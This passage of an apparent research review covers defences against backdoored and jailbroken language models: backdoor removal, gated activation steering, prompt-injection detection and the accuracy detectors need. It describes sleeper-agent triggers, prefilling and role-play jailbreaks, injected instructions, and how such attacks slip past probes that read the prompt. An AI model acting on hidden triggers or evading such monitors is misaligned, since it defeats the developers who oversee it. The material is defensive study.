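Regime-blindness therefore needs labels and a detector during training, but no switch at run time. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a defence that doesn't depend on knowing the trigger, since in principle it would disable any trigger that works by letting the model recognise that it is in deployment. In the experiments, however, the labels marked exactly the cue that set off the misbehaviour, such as the year. The method is untested on triggers that the labels don't reflect. It can also hide useful information, because a model often has good reasons to know the date or whether debug mode is on.

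### Training against injected states

Latent adversarial training needs less knowledge of the trigger because it searches the model's activations, rather than its inputs, for what makes it misbehave. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that cause misbehaviour and trains the model to behave well on them, so it helps mainly with the kinds of input that somebody tries. In *Sleeper Agents*, it sometimes strengthened the backdoor.

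In the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues developed, each training example has a prompt, a good response and a bad response. Two steps alternate:

1. With the model's weights fixed, find a small change δ to the prompt's activations that makes the bad response as likely as possible.
2. With δ in place, adjust the weights to make the good response more likely.

The researchers limited the size of δ and usually applied it at four layers spread evenly through the model. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

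A trigger has to act through the activations. If it pushes them into a region that produces the bad response, and δ can push them there too, then training against δ may disable the backdoor without anyone finding the trigger. In effect, the method injects a state and trains the model to behave well in it. Whether the model also behaves well in the natural state depends on how similar the two states are. The same gap between injected and natural states made the results on pain hard to interpret.

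Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks as well as backdoors. For Llama 3 8B, they combined it with a similar attack on the model's input embeddings. Attacks by a rewording model succeeded 3.3% of the time, down from 14.3% with ordinary refusal training. The success rate of attacks in which the user writes the start of the model's reply fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on a broad knowledge test dropped from 63.9% to 61.3%. By the earlier measure, selectivity under the rewording attack rose from about 0.86 to 0.97. Because the comparison added both kinds of training at once, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the latent part. Sheshadri and colleagues also found some jailbreaks by hand that still worked.

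For backdoors, they started from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The training used only a rough description of the bad response and did not include the trigger. Adding latent attacks removed the backdoors much more effectively, but response quality was somewhat lower than with preference training alone. For one backdoor, preference training alone raised the model's reward on prompts without the trigger from 2.64 to 3.56, while the combined method raised it only to 3.08.

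Sheshadri and colleagues were probably too optimistic in suggesting that latent adversarial training solves the sleeper-agent problem, judging by later results for similar methods. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, review three other ways of removing backdoors from language models without knowing the trigger. BEEAR, the most similar to latent adversarial training, finds changes to a model's embeddings that bring out unwanted responses and trains the model to respond safely under them. How well these methods work depends on the model and the attack.

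The developer also has to know roughly what the bad response looks like. For classifiers, a program can sometimes work this out. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes, for each class, the smallest change in the internal representation that would make the network assign any clean example to that class. It treats the class with an unusual result as the backdoor's target, then fine-tunes the model using that class's change. Identifying the target is a detection step inside a removal method, and it assumes that only one class has a backdoor. A language model has no short list of possible answers to search in this way.

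Checking whether the training worked is a harder problem. The researchers could measure their success because they had the triggers, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor would have no trigger to test. If the bad response stopped appearing, the training might have worked, or perhaps nobody had tried the right input.

### Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known

Knowing the trigger makes the problem much easier. A developer can put it into ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to answer as though it weren't there. Kim and colleagues instead edit the weights directly, using a method called NEEDLE.

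They first compute a backdoor direction b as the difference in means between responses to prompts with the trigger and responses to ordinary prompts, then remove the component along the ordinary mean. Removing b from the model disabled the backdoor but also made the model give more harmful answers, because b overlaps with the directions that produce refusals. Protecting only the main refusal direction wasn't enough because most of the overlap lay outside it, so they protect four refusal directions.

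Let u be what remains of b after subtracting the part that lies within those four directions. If W is the matrix that a layer uses to write its output, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Before the edit, the layer writes Wz for an input z. The edit changes this output in proportion to b·Wz, the amount the layer would have written along the backdoor direction b. This is the earlier soft gate, built permanently into the weights. The edited layer writes nothing along b, because b·u = ‖u‖², and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged, because u is at right angles to all of them.

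Protecting refusals makes the edit larger, moving the layer's output 1/‖u‖ times as far as simply removing b would. If the refusal directions accounted for 64% of b's squared length, ‖u‖ would be 0.6 and the output would move 1.7 times as far. If they accounted for all of it, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible. Changes in early layers also affect later ones, so Kim and colleagues edit layers 12 to 34 in order and correct the remaining drift in the refusal directions as they go.

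Across several model families and attacks, NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared, including 0% on attacks that insert malicious code. It also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts the least. The preprint is still under peer review, but its results suggest that when the trigger is known, a permanent edit can be very selective without a gate.

However, the developer still uses the trigger to produce labelled examples of the backdoored state, by adding it to prompts, and to check whether the backdoor still works. Kim and colleagues say that their method complements methods that find triggers. Their method would do nothing about a second backdoor that nobody had discovered.

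### Removing backdoors without detecting them

The clearest argument that a defence doesn't need a detector comes from theory. In 2022, Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find without breaking standard cryptography. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can still remove such backdoors in some cases without detecting them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

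The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives a wrong answer to a random 15% of questions. To add x and y, we choose a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the two results. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 20, P computes 57, then 25, then 82.

This uses P three times, so if the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, which is worse than using P once. But each new u gives a new set of questions, and the correct final answer stays the same, so we can repeat the procedure and take the majority answer without knowing which questions P gets wrong. After 101 repetitions, the majority answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time, and more repetitions make errors even rarer.

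A backdoored classifier presents a similar problem. In the paper's example, a tax agency buys a model to spot fraudulent returns. The model is accurate on average, but its seller knows a small change to any return, such as a different way of writing the address, that gets it approved. The defender can't trust the model's answer on a particular return x*, so it runs the model on other, random inputs and works out the answer for x* from the model's answers to those.

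This requires a known relation between the right answers. If the right answer is a linear function of the input, the defender can pick two random points on a line through x*, ask the model about both, and extend the straight line through its two answers to x*. Doing this many times and taking the median removes the effect of the few corrupted answers. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables n, and the defender needs no correctly labelled examples.

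The correction loses accuracy because extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic version of the theorem, the suspect model has to be about 20n times more accurate on most inputs than the corrected answer will be, where n is the number of input variables. With 4,096 variables, the factor is about 82,000. A refined version does much better if the defender has some labelled examples and the noise in them isn't malicious. For polynomials, the loss of accuracy grows very quickly with the degree, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable for the method's strongest guarantee.

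All of the constructions rest on these assumptions:

- The suspect model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The true answers are close to a function with a known, simple structure: linear, polynomial, or a sum of a few large terms of a particular kind.
- Typical inputs are spread evenly over a known set.
- The attacker controls the model, but not the data that it will meet.

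Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the true answers follow no pattern, correcting the suspect model takes at least as many resources as training a new one.

None of the constructions covers language models, and it is hard to see how they would. Prompts aren't spread evenly over all possible strings. Unlike with addition, there is no known rule for working out a good answer to one prompt from the answers to random other prompts. A prompt often has many good answers, so it is unclear what the median or majority answer would be.

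Paraphrasing a prompt many times and taking the most common kind of answer would not be a reliable substitute. Like an existing defence called randomised smoothing, it tests the model on inputs close to the suspect one. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that this fails against backdoors because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all the nearby inputs. If the trigger is the year 2024, every faithful paraphrase will still contain 2024. The assumption of good average accuracy also excludes a model whose ordinary behaviour is the problem.

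### What each defence needs

The defences differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand and what it takes to check the result.

| Defence | Known beforehand | Needed to check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated steering | Examples of the state | Situations that produce the state | Misses and false alarms |
| Always-on steering | Examples of the state | Situations that produce the state | Side effects for every user |
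| Regime-blind training | Which examples belong to which regime | A probe and behavioural tests | Useful information is lost, and the misbehaviour can return |
| Latent adversarial training | Roughly what the bad response looks like | The trigger, or situations that produce the state | Some loss of capability, and uneven results |
| Weight orthogonalisation | The trigger | The trigger | Covers only known triggers |
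| Oblivious removal | The structure of the right answers | Labelled examples | Doesn't extend to language models |

Only oblivious removal needs no detector for any of the three jobs. Among the defences that work on language models, latent adversarial training comes closest, because a developer can often describe the bad response without being able to recognise the state behind it. A developer worried about desperation could use it to train against blackmail and cheating without ever building a desperation probe. They would still need to find conversations that make the model desperate to know whether the training had worked.

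## How do existing defences decide when to switch on?

Most existing gates detect harmful requests or toxic text, which people can label by reading, rather than distress or deceptive intent. The designs differ in which tokens they read, how they turn a measurement into a decision, and whether they can change that decision while the model is writing.

### Thresholds on the prompt

Later work often uses conditional activation steering, or CAST, as a baseline. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built it from two vectors. A condition vector c determines when to act, and a behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal. To find c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with an ordinary instruction, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. They took the direction along which these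 averages vary most, instead of a difference of means.

While the model runs, CAST compares the activation h at a chosen layer with its own projection onto c:

s = cos(h, p), where p = ((h·c)/(c·c)) c

If s falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ, the gate is 1 and CAST adds αv. Otherwise the gate is 0. Projecting h onto c discards the sign, so s is just the size of the cosine between h and c, and an activation that points along c gets the same score as one that points directly away from it. (In practice the researchers also apply a function that squashes large values of p, which changes the numbers a little.)

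The formula doesn't specify which side of the threshold means "harmful", so a search over layers, thresholds and both sides keeps the combination with the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the search selected layer 7 and a gate that switches on when s is below 0.048. On new prompts, the model's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones.

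Lee and colleagues could also combine conditions, such as refusing both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, or reverse the comparison so that a model refuses everything outside one subject. This suggests that CAST detects something closer to the topic of the prompt than to a state of the model.

CAST checks its condition only while the model processes the prompt, and searches for the best layer among the first 15, according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the official code. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out that once steering is on, it stays on for the whole reply, so one wrong decision at the start affects everything that follows. When that paper applied CAST to toxic text on three small models, the best settings reached an F1 of only 70% to 73%, and the gate often stayed off when steering would have helped.

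SafeSwitch tries to predict the model's answer as well as classify the request. A harmful answer needs both a harmful request and a model that complies with it, so Han and colleagues trained two small networks on the model's activations and multiplied their outputs:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If the product exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch turns on its refusal head. This is a set of extra weights in the final step, where the model turns its last activations into probabilities for the next token. Earlier layers run as before, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

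SafeSwitch multiplies the predicted probability that a request is harmful by the predicted probability that the model will comply, and turns on a refusal head if the product is high enough. If a request is blatantly harmful but the model is about to refuse it anyway, the product might be 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.1, and the head stays off. If a disguise makes compliance likely, the product might be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the head turns on. But two fairly confident predictions of 0.7 give only 0.49, which leaves it off. Developers can lower the threshold to get more refusals. On the safety benchmarks, SafeSwitch cut harmful outputs by more than 80%. Readings from deeper layers gave better predictions but took more computation.

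### A gate without a threshold

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, avoid an explicit decision. They replace the fixed steering vector with a matrix Δ, which calculates a vector from the activation itself:

h ← h + λΔh

The aim is for Δh to be almost zero on benign prompts and close to the refusal direction r on malicious ones. The researchers build Δ in two steps, using activations at the last token of each prompt:

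1. Find the directions in which benign activations have almost no component. A projection P keeps only the part of h that lies in those directions, so Ph is close to zero for benign prompts.
2. Fit a second matrix M so that MPh is as close as possible to r for malicious prompts, with a penalty that keeps the matrix from growing too large. Then Δ = MP.

For example, suppose activations had two numbers and benign ones always had the form (x, 0). P would keep only the second number. If a typical malicious activation were (3, 2), the fitted map, ignoring the penalty, would multiply r by half the second number. The benign activation (5, 0) would receive no steering, (3, 2) would receive all of r, and (4, 0.5) would receive a quarter of it. AlphaSteer is therefore a soft gate whose strength depends on how far the activation lies outside the benign range.

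Sheng and colleagues tested seven types of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that failed, and the second is the model's average score on four benchmarks of ordinary usefulness.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal direction always added | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
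| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many attacks as constant steering did and barely reduced the models' usefulness. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped only 63% of requests written in code or cipher. It was not tested on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

CAST scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks with all three models, although the models still answered 76% to 94% of harmless questions that sound alarming. Sheng and colleagues think its gate misclassified the maths problems as malicious prompts. That is plausible if the researchers tuned the gate on everyday instructions, which give little information about how to classify maths problems. But a score of exactly zero on three different models could also mean that they set CAST up incorrectly.

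AlphaSteer also depends on its benign examples, because it avoids steering a harmless prompt only if the prompt's activation resembles those of the benign prompts used to calculate P. An unusual but harmless prompt's activation could have a large component outside the range of those benign activations, and AlphaSteer would then steer it unnecessarily.

### Gates that can act during the reply

GAPS, from Fereidouni and colleagues, updates its decision at every new token and decides separately for each neuron, which here means one of the numbers in h. It works together with a gate for the whole token, such as CAST's or the one in Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which scales the intervention by a probe's output. GAPS reads and steers the newest token at layer 15, so it can respond to toxic text that appears only after the model has started writing.

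GAPS steers a neuron only if it passes two tests. The first, run in advance, measures how well the neuron alone separates unwanted text from wanted text. The neuron passes only if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected from chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC has to be below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

The second test runs at every token. For each neuron, the researchers fit one bell curve to its values in unwanted text and another to its values in wanted text. If x is the neuron's current value, GAPS steers it only when

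p(x | unwanted) / [p(x | unwanted) + p(x | wanted)] > ½

If a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in ordinary text, with the same spread in each, GAPS steers it only when its value is above 1. This rule assumes that toxic and ordinary text are equally common, which is rarely true.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods under the same limit on how much capability the model could lose. Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma 3 4B's continuations were toxic. DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Adding GAPS to CAST helped less, reducing the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%. Removing a particular topic, such as football or babies, was harder. With CAST and GAPS together, the topic still appeared about half as often as without steering.

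Activation capping responds to a change in the model's persona instead of to harmful content. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a direction that measures how closely the model resembles its default assistant persona, as opposed to the other characters it can play. If the component of h along this axis falls below a floor τ, capping raises it to τ. Otherwise it changes nothing:

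h ← h + max(0, τ − h·v̂) v̂

A floor of 5 raises an activation that measures 3 by 2 and leaves one that measures 6 unchanged. Capping is therefore a soft gate, like removing a direction. The researchers saw useful effects only when they capped several layers at once. For Qwen3-32B, the best range was layers 46 to 53.

To choose the floor τ, Lu and colleagues measured 912,000 samples per model, some with the model as the default assistant and others with it playing different characters. They set τ at the 25th percentile, which is roughly the average for the assistant's own responses. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the floor, so capping would make many small corrections to ordinary replies as well as larger ones when the model has drifted.

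The right floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary replies in another language lie below the English floor, capping will change them even when the model hasn't drifted, and if they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping starts.

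### What a single reading misses

The last token of a prompt has access to all of the text, but its activation may not retain everything from earlier in the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this on three models with probes like SafeSwitch's. Doda trained the probes on benign prompts and plain harmful ones, then tested them on new harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak wrappers such as role play. The table gives the percentage of prompts each detector flagged.

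| Prompts and detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, last token | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Wrapped harmful requests, last token | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless but alarming prompts, last token | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Wrapped harmful requests, whole user text | 98.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Harmless but alarming prompts, whole user text | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

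When SafeSwitch misses a harmful request, its refusal head stays off. The model may still refuse by itself, but if it doesn't, nothing else in the defence corrects the mistake. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but it would also raise false-alarm rates that are already high.

A larger probe didn't reliably help either. Doda increased the width of the probe's internal layer from 64 to 1,024, which raised detection of wrapped requests from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo. The probe seems to use the wrong directions. Doda calculated the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and benign prompts, and found that 96% to 98% of its squared length lay in directions the probe doesn't use.

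Doda ran the same probe on every token of the prompt. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, the original harmful request could be found inside the wrapper, and the probe flagged all 279 at the request's tokens. This suggests the signal was there but had faded by the last token. But the probe also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless but alarming prompt. A defence that used the highest score anywhere in the prompt would have flagged all the jailbreaks and all of those harmless prompts.

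It worked much better to look at how the activations change from token to token. Doda compressed each activation to 64 numbers, then fitted two statistical models of the sequence, known as hidden Markov models, to plain harmful prompts and to benign ones. For a user's text of T tokens, the score is

score = (1/T) [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | benign)]

A positive score means that the harmful model fits the sequence better. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts, so the good results on jailbreaks did not come from tuning on them. But the main tests did not include harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers, so some of the score may reflect the wrapper or its length. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished defence.

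Some harm begins only in the reply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, so the model continues as if it had already agreed to help. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared five settings on seven models: no defence, constant steering, CAST, AlphaSteer, and steering gated by a probe on the prompt. Mitra concluded that gates that read only the prompt miss these attacks, but added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code left the experimental results unsupported.

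In the withdrawn results, half of the prefilling attacks succeeded against AlphaSteer on two models, and the success rate was at least 28% for every prompt-only method on every model. Mitra proposed a probe on the average activation over the first five generated tokens, which would halt the reply if it fired. It reportedly stopped all 40 attacks on each of the seven models. The paper also reported that adding 150 varied harmless examples to a probe's training data cut false alarms on unfamiliar prompts from 80–100% to 0–1%. Using varied examples is still sensible, especially given CAST's results on maths, but these figures can't support it until someone repeats the experiments correctly.

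Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the code. A gate that acts only when the activation at one layer looks different from a benign reference will stay off during any attack that makes that activation look benign. In the two-number version of AlphaSteer, if an attack changed a harmful activation from (3, 2) to (3, 0), AlphaSteer wouldn't steer it. This follows from the design, but it doesn't show that real attacks can move activations that far, which the experiments were supposed to show.

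Checking every generated token doesn't avoid the problem in principle, because an attack could keep those activations looking benign too. The same is true of Mitra's own probe. A later reading does have an advantage, because it can use what the model has written so far.

### When the detector fires and the model misbehaves anyway

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) studies indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. It found that a defence could detect an attack without stopping it. Its own defence subtracts a fixed direction from every token of text that the agent's tools retrieve, without using a detector to check whether the text contains an attack.

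For comparison, Russinovich rebuilt a rival defence called AGRI from its published description. AGRI uses a probe to look for signs of an injection in the model's activations. If the probe fires, AGRI inserts reasoning at the start of the model's response. Against an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions, the probe often fired and AGRI inserted its reasoning, but the model carried out the attack anyway, because the inserted text could only influence its decision.

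Russinovich doesn't give a rate for this failure, and AGRI was still effective overall. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker succeeded in 67.3% of cases with no defence, 17.5% with CounterSteer and 14.3% with AGRI. But AGRI kept only 78.0% of the model's performance on ordinary tasks, compared with 90.6% for CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, in a test with fixed attacks, CounterSteer let through fewer attacks than AGRI (7.2% compared with 10.0%) but kept only 94.1% of performance, while AGRI caused no measured loss.

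Steering the activations directly can fail in the same way, as Galeone and colleagues found with invented places and people. Russinovich found a "prohibition" direction that separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it left the success rate at about 30%. The direction probably reflected the result of the model's decision, not its cause. CounterSteer therefore tests each candidate direction both ways where it can. Subtracting the direction must reduce how often the model follows injected instructions, and adding it must have the opposite effect. The model must also keep acting on legitimate requests. The builder of a gated defence could run the same test before connecting a probe to an intervention.

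Sometimes the useful signal arrives too late, when the model is already carrying out the attack. In one type of injection, the agent takes the action the user wanted, but with a detail the attacker has changed. Probes on the prompt were near chance at predicting whether the model would do this, with an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.53. The AUROC rose to between 0.82 and 0.90 when the model was writing the altered detail.

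Russinovich then tried steering at each generation step along the direction found at that step. This made no detectable difference: 4 of 65 attacks succeeded in one condition and 5 of 65 in the other. With so few successes, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. In a separate test, an attacker that searched for effective wordings broke 13 of 18 cases without the added steering and 11 with it, only a small reduction.

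A gate could instead block the action at that point without having to change the model's decision. But with an AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9, it would let some attacks through or block some legitimate actions.

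## How accurate would the detector have to be?

The accuracy a detector needs depends on how often the state occurs, how much harm it leads to, and how bad a needless intervention would be. Good estimates of these don't yet exist for states such as desperation or deceptive intent, so the inputs in the worked examples below are illustrative.

### Rare states make most flags false

Suppose a state occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a detector has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million conversations, 100 are in the state and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. So only 95 of the 10,094 conversations it flags are in the state.

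The share of flags that are real is called precision. If p is the frequency of the state (its base rate), m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = p(1−m) / [p(1−m) + (1−p)f]

which here is 0.94%. A flag is still informative, since it makes the state 94 times as likely as before. But a detector that missed nothing would only raise precision to 0.99%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

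This problem is often easy to miss in testing because test sets contain so many positive cases. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormal AI agents. In the test sets with both positive and negative cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. One of the detectors they tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

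That detector's precision also depended on which harmless sessions it monitored. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% if the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all designed to resemble attacks. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the harmless sessions used to measure it. These detectors read records of tool calls, but the same arithmetic applies to detectors that read activations.

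Raising the threshold doesn't always help much. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from agent safety monitors were false, and that true and false alarms often had similar scores.

### Gated or always on?

Low precision may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a small intervention. To compare a gated defence with an always-on one, let h be the probability of harm in the state without the intervention and h′ the probability with it. Let L be the loss from harm and c the cost of intervening needlessly, in the same units. The average loss per conversation is

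always on: p h′L + (1−p)c

gated: p[(1−m)h′ + m h]L + (1−p)f c

Subtracting the first from the second gives

gated − always on = p m(h−h′)L − (1−p)(1−f)c

The first term is the extra harm from misses, and the second is the saving from leaving other conversations alone. If the intervention reduces harm at all, the gate is better only when

m < (1−p)(1−f)c / [p(h−h′)L]

If L = 10,000 and c = 0.01, one harm is as bad as a million needless interventions. With p = 0.0001, f = 0.01 and h−h′ = 0.5, the limit on the miss rate is then 0.0099/0.5, or about 2%. The detector in the first example misses 5%, so the developer would do better to leave the intervention on all the time.

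The table gives the losses per million conversations, assuming that h = 0.5 and the intervention prevents all of the harm.

| Defence | Harm | Needless interventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Always on | 0 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Gate with 5% misses | 25,000 | 100 | 25,100 |
| Gate with 1% misses | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

The first detector's 9,999 false alarms cost 100 in total and its five misses cost 25,000, so with these inputs it doesn't matter much that 99% of its flags are false. Even a false-alarm rate of 10% would lower the limit on misses only from 2.0% to 1.8%.

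The other inputs matter far more. If the penalty for a needless intervention is ten times as large, the gate can miss up to 20% of cases and still be the better choice. The same is true if the state is ten times rarer, because an always-on defence then prevents fewer harms for the same side effects. If the penalty is above about 0.5, having no defence is better than having an always-on one.

The gate also has to be better than no defence, which requires

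p(1−m)(h−h′)L > (1−p)f c

A pain gate would probably fail this condition, because Tagliabue and colleagues saw no harmful choices in abusive conversations without steering, which suggests that h−h′ is close to zero.

Real developers may weigh the errors differently from this example, in which a percentage point of misses counts 50 times as much as a percentage point of false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* set thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of misses, because real attacks are very rare and the developers almost never wanted to flag an ordinary prompt. With those weights, any useful gate is better than acting on every prompt.

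The inequality leaves several things out:

- A gated defence can use a stronger intervention than an always-on one, because fewer users experience its side effects. The two defences would then have different values of h′ and c.
- An always-on defence may also prevent or cause harm outside the state.
- Attackers can learn what the detector misses, which raises both m and p.
- Costs may not add up evenly. A review team that can read 500 conversations a day can't read 10,000, however little each one costs.

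These quantities are also hard to measure. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar trade-off between the benefit of catching unsafe behaviour and the harm from false alarms, but does not measure that harm in any of the four settings it tests.

### How errors accumulate over long tasks

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a gate that reads the activations at every step has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

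1 − (1−f)ⁿ

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would have about an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a 200-step task. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.005%.

Errors within a task are unlikely to be independent, because the steps share most of their text. For example, if an agent is legitimately testing a company's security, many of its steps may look suspicious for the same reason. As Gao notes, without assuming independence we know only that the false-alarm rate per task lies between f and nf, here 0.1% and 20%. The average number of false alarms stays at 0.2 per task. If false alarms cluster, fewer tasks have any, but the users doing those tasks get many.

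The detector would miss fewer states if its errors at different steps were independent. Suppose a state lasts for five steps and the detector misses it 30% of the time at each one. With independent errors, it would miss the state at all five steps only 0.2% of the time. But if the misses occur because something about certain conversations hides the state throughout, it would still miss the whole state 30% of the time, and reading the activations more often wouldn't help.

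Calibrating the detector on whole tasks avoids having to guess how its errors are related. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for agents whose steps another model scores. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm during a successful task, however many steps the task takes. This limit does not guarantee a low miss rate, since a detector that never raises an alarm would also meet it.

### When the worst cases are the ones missed

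The inequality multiplies an average miss rate by an average loss, which is correct only if the detector is equally likely to miss mild and severe cases. In general, the average loss from misses (before multiplying by h−h′) is

E[L × missed] = m E[L] + Cov(L, missed)

where "missed" is 1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise. The covariance is positive when misses are more common among severe cases. The miss rate to use in the inequality is then E[L × missed]/E[L], which weights each case by its harm.

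In the Gemini results, the probe that the researchers selected missed 8.6% of plain attack requests, but 42.5% of those that another model had disguised as part of a story. Suppose that a tenth of real attacks use such disguises, and that each does ten times as much harm as a plain attack because the attackers are more skilled. The probe would then miss 12% of attacks, or 26% if attacks are weighted by the harm they do.

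The same could happen with deceptive intent if the models that are best at deceiving people are also the hardest to detect. A test set of mostly obvious lies would then give a miss rate that is much too low.

### How many labelled cases does it take?

Suppose that the true error rate is r. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1−r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the rule of thumb from the earlier examples:

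r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a detector makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a detector misses less than 2% of cases, a developer needs about 150 labelled cases in the state, with no misses. If the detector misses one, the developer needs about 240 cases.

If the state occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the developer would have to search about 1.5 million conversations to find 150 natural cases. The developer can't use the detector to find them, because the cases it misses would never enter the sample. Reviewing the flagged conversations measures precision but not how many cases the detector misses. In the first example, the five missed cases are spread among 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 198,000 of them to find one on average.

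False-alarm rates are easier to measure because conversations outside the state are plentiful, but confirming a very low rate still takes a large sample. One of the text classifiers that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, which shows only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.4%. It caught 76% of the attacks, so if one session in 10,000 were an attack, as few as 2% of its alarms could be real attacks.

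The cases also have to be independent, so 200 steps from one conversation don't count as 200 trials. On one web-agent benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent groups of safe tasks for setting a threshold. Showing a false-alarm rate below 5% would have taken 59 groups, and below 10% would have taken 29. The rule for choosing a threshold therefore left the alarm permanently off. Gao didn't count the lack of false alarms as a success.

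Developers can get more positive cases by writing prompts that are likely to produce the state, but the bound then applies to those prompts and may not hold for ordinary conversations. Even two samples from one benchmark can differ. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow instructions planted in tool results, Gao calibrated thresholds to keep false alarms below 10%. On new tasks, the main monitors that read activations gave false alarms at rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If both sets of tasks came from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would be about 0.2%.

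### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, so it doesn't depend on how rare the state is or what the errors cost. It also averages over all thresholds, including those that nobody would use. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A gives 95% of the cases in the state higher scores than every case outside it, and gives the other 5% lower scores than every case outside it.
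- Detector B gives every case in the state a higher score than 95% of the cases outside it, but a lower score than the remaining 5%.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95, so a developer can't use AUROC to choose between them. In a million conversations with 100 in the state, A can flag 95 real cases with no false alarms. B can find all 100, but with about 50,000 false alarms. With the costs used above, B is much better, because A's five misses cost 25,000 in total and B's false alarms cost only 500. If a needless intervention cost more than about 0.5, A would be better.

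Published results show similar gaps. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The average AUROC on six outside datasets was above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of those conversations.

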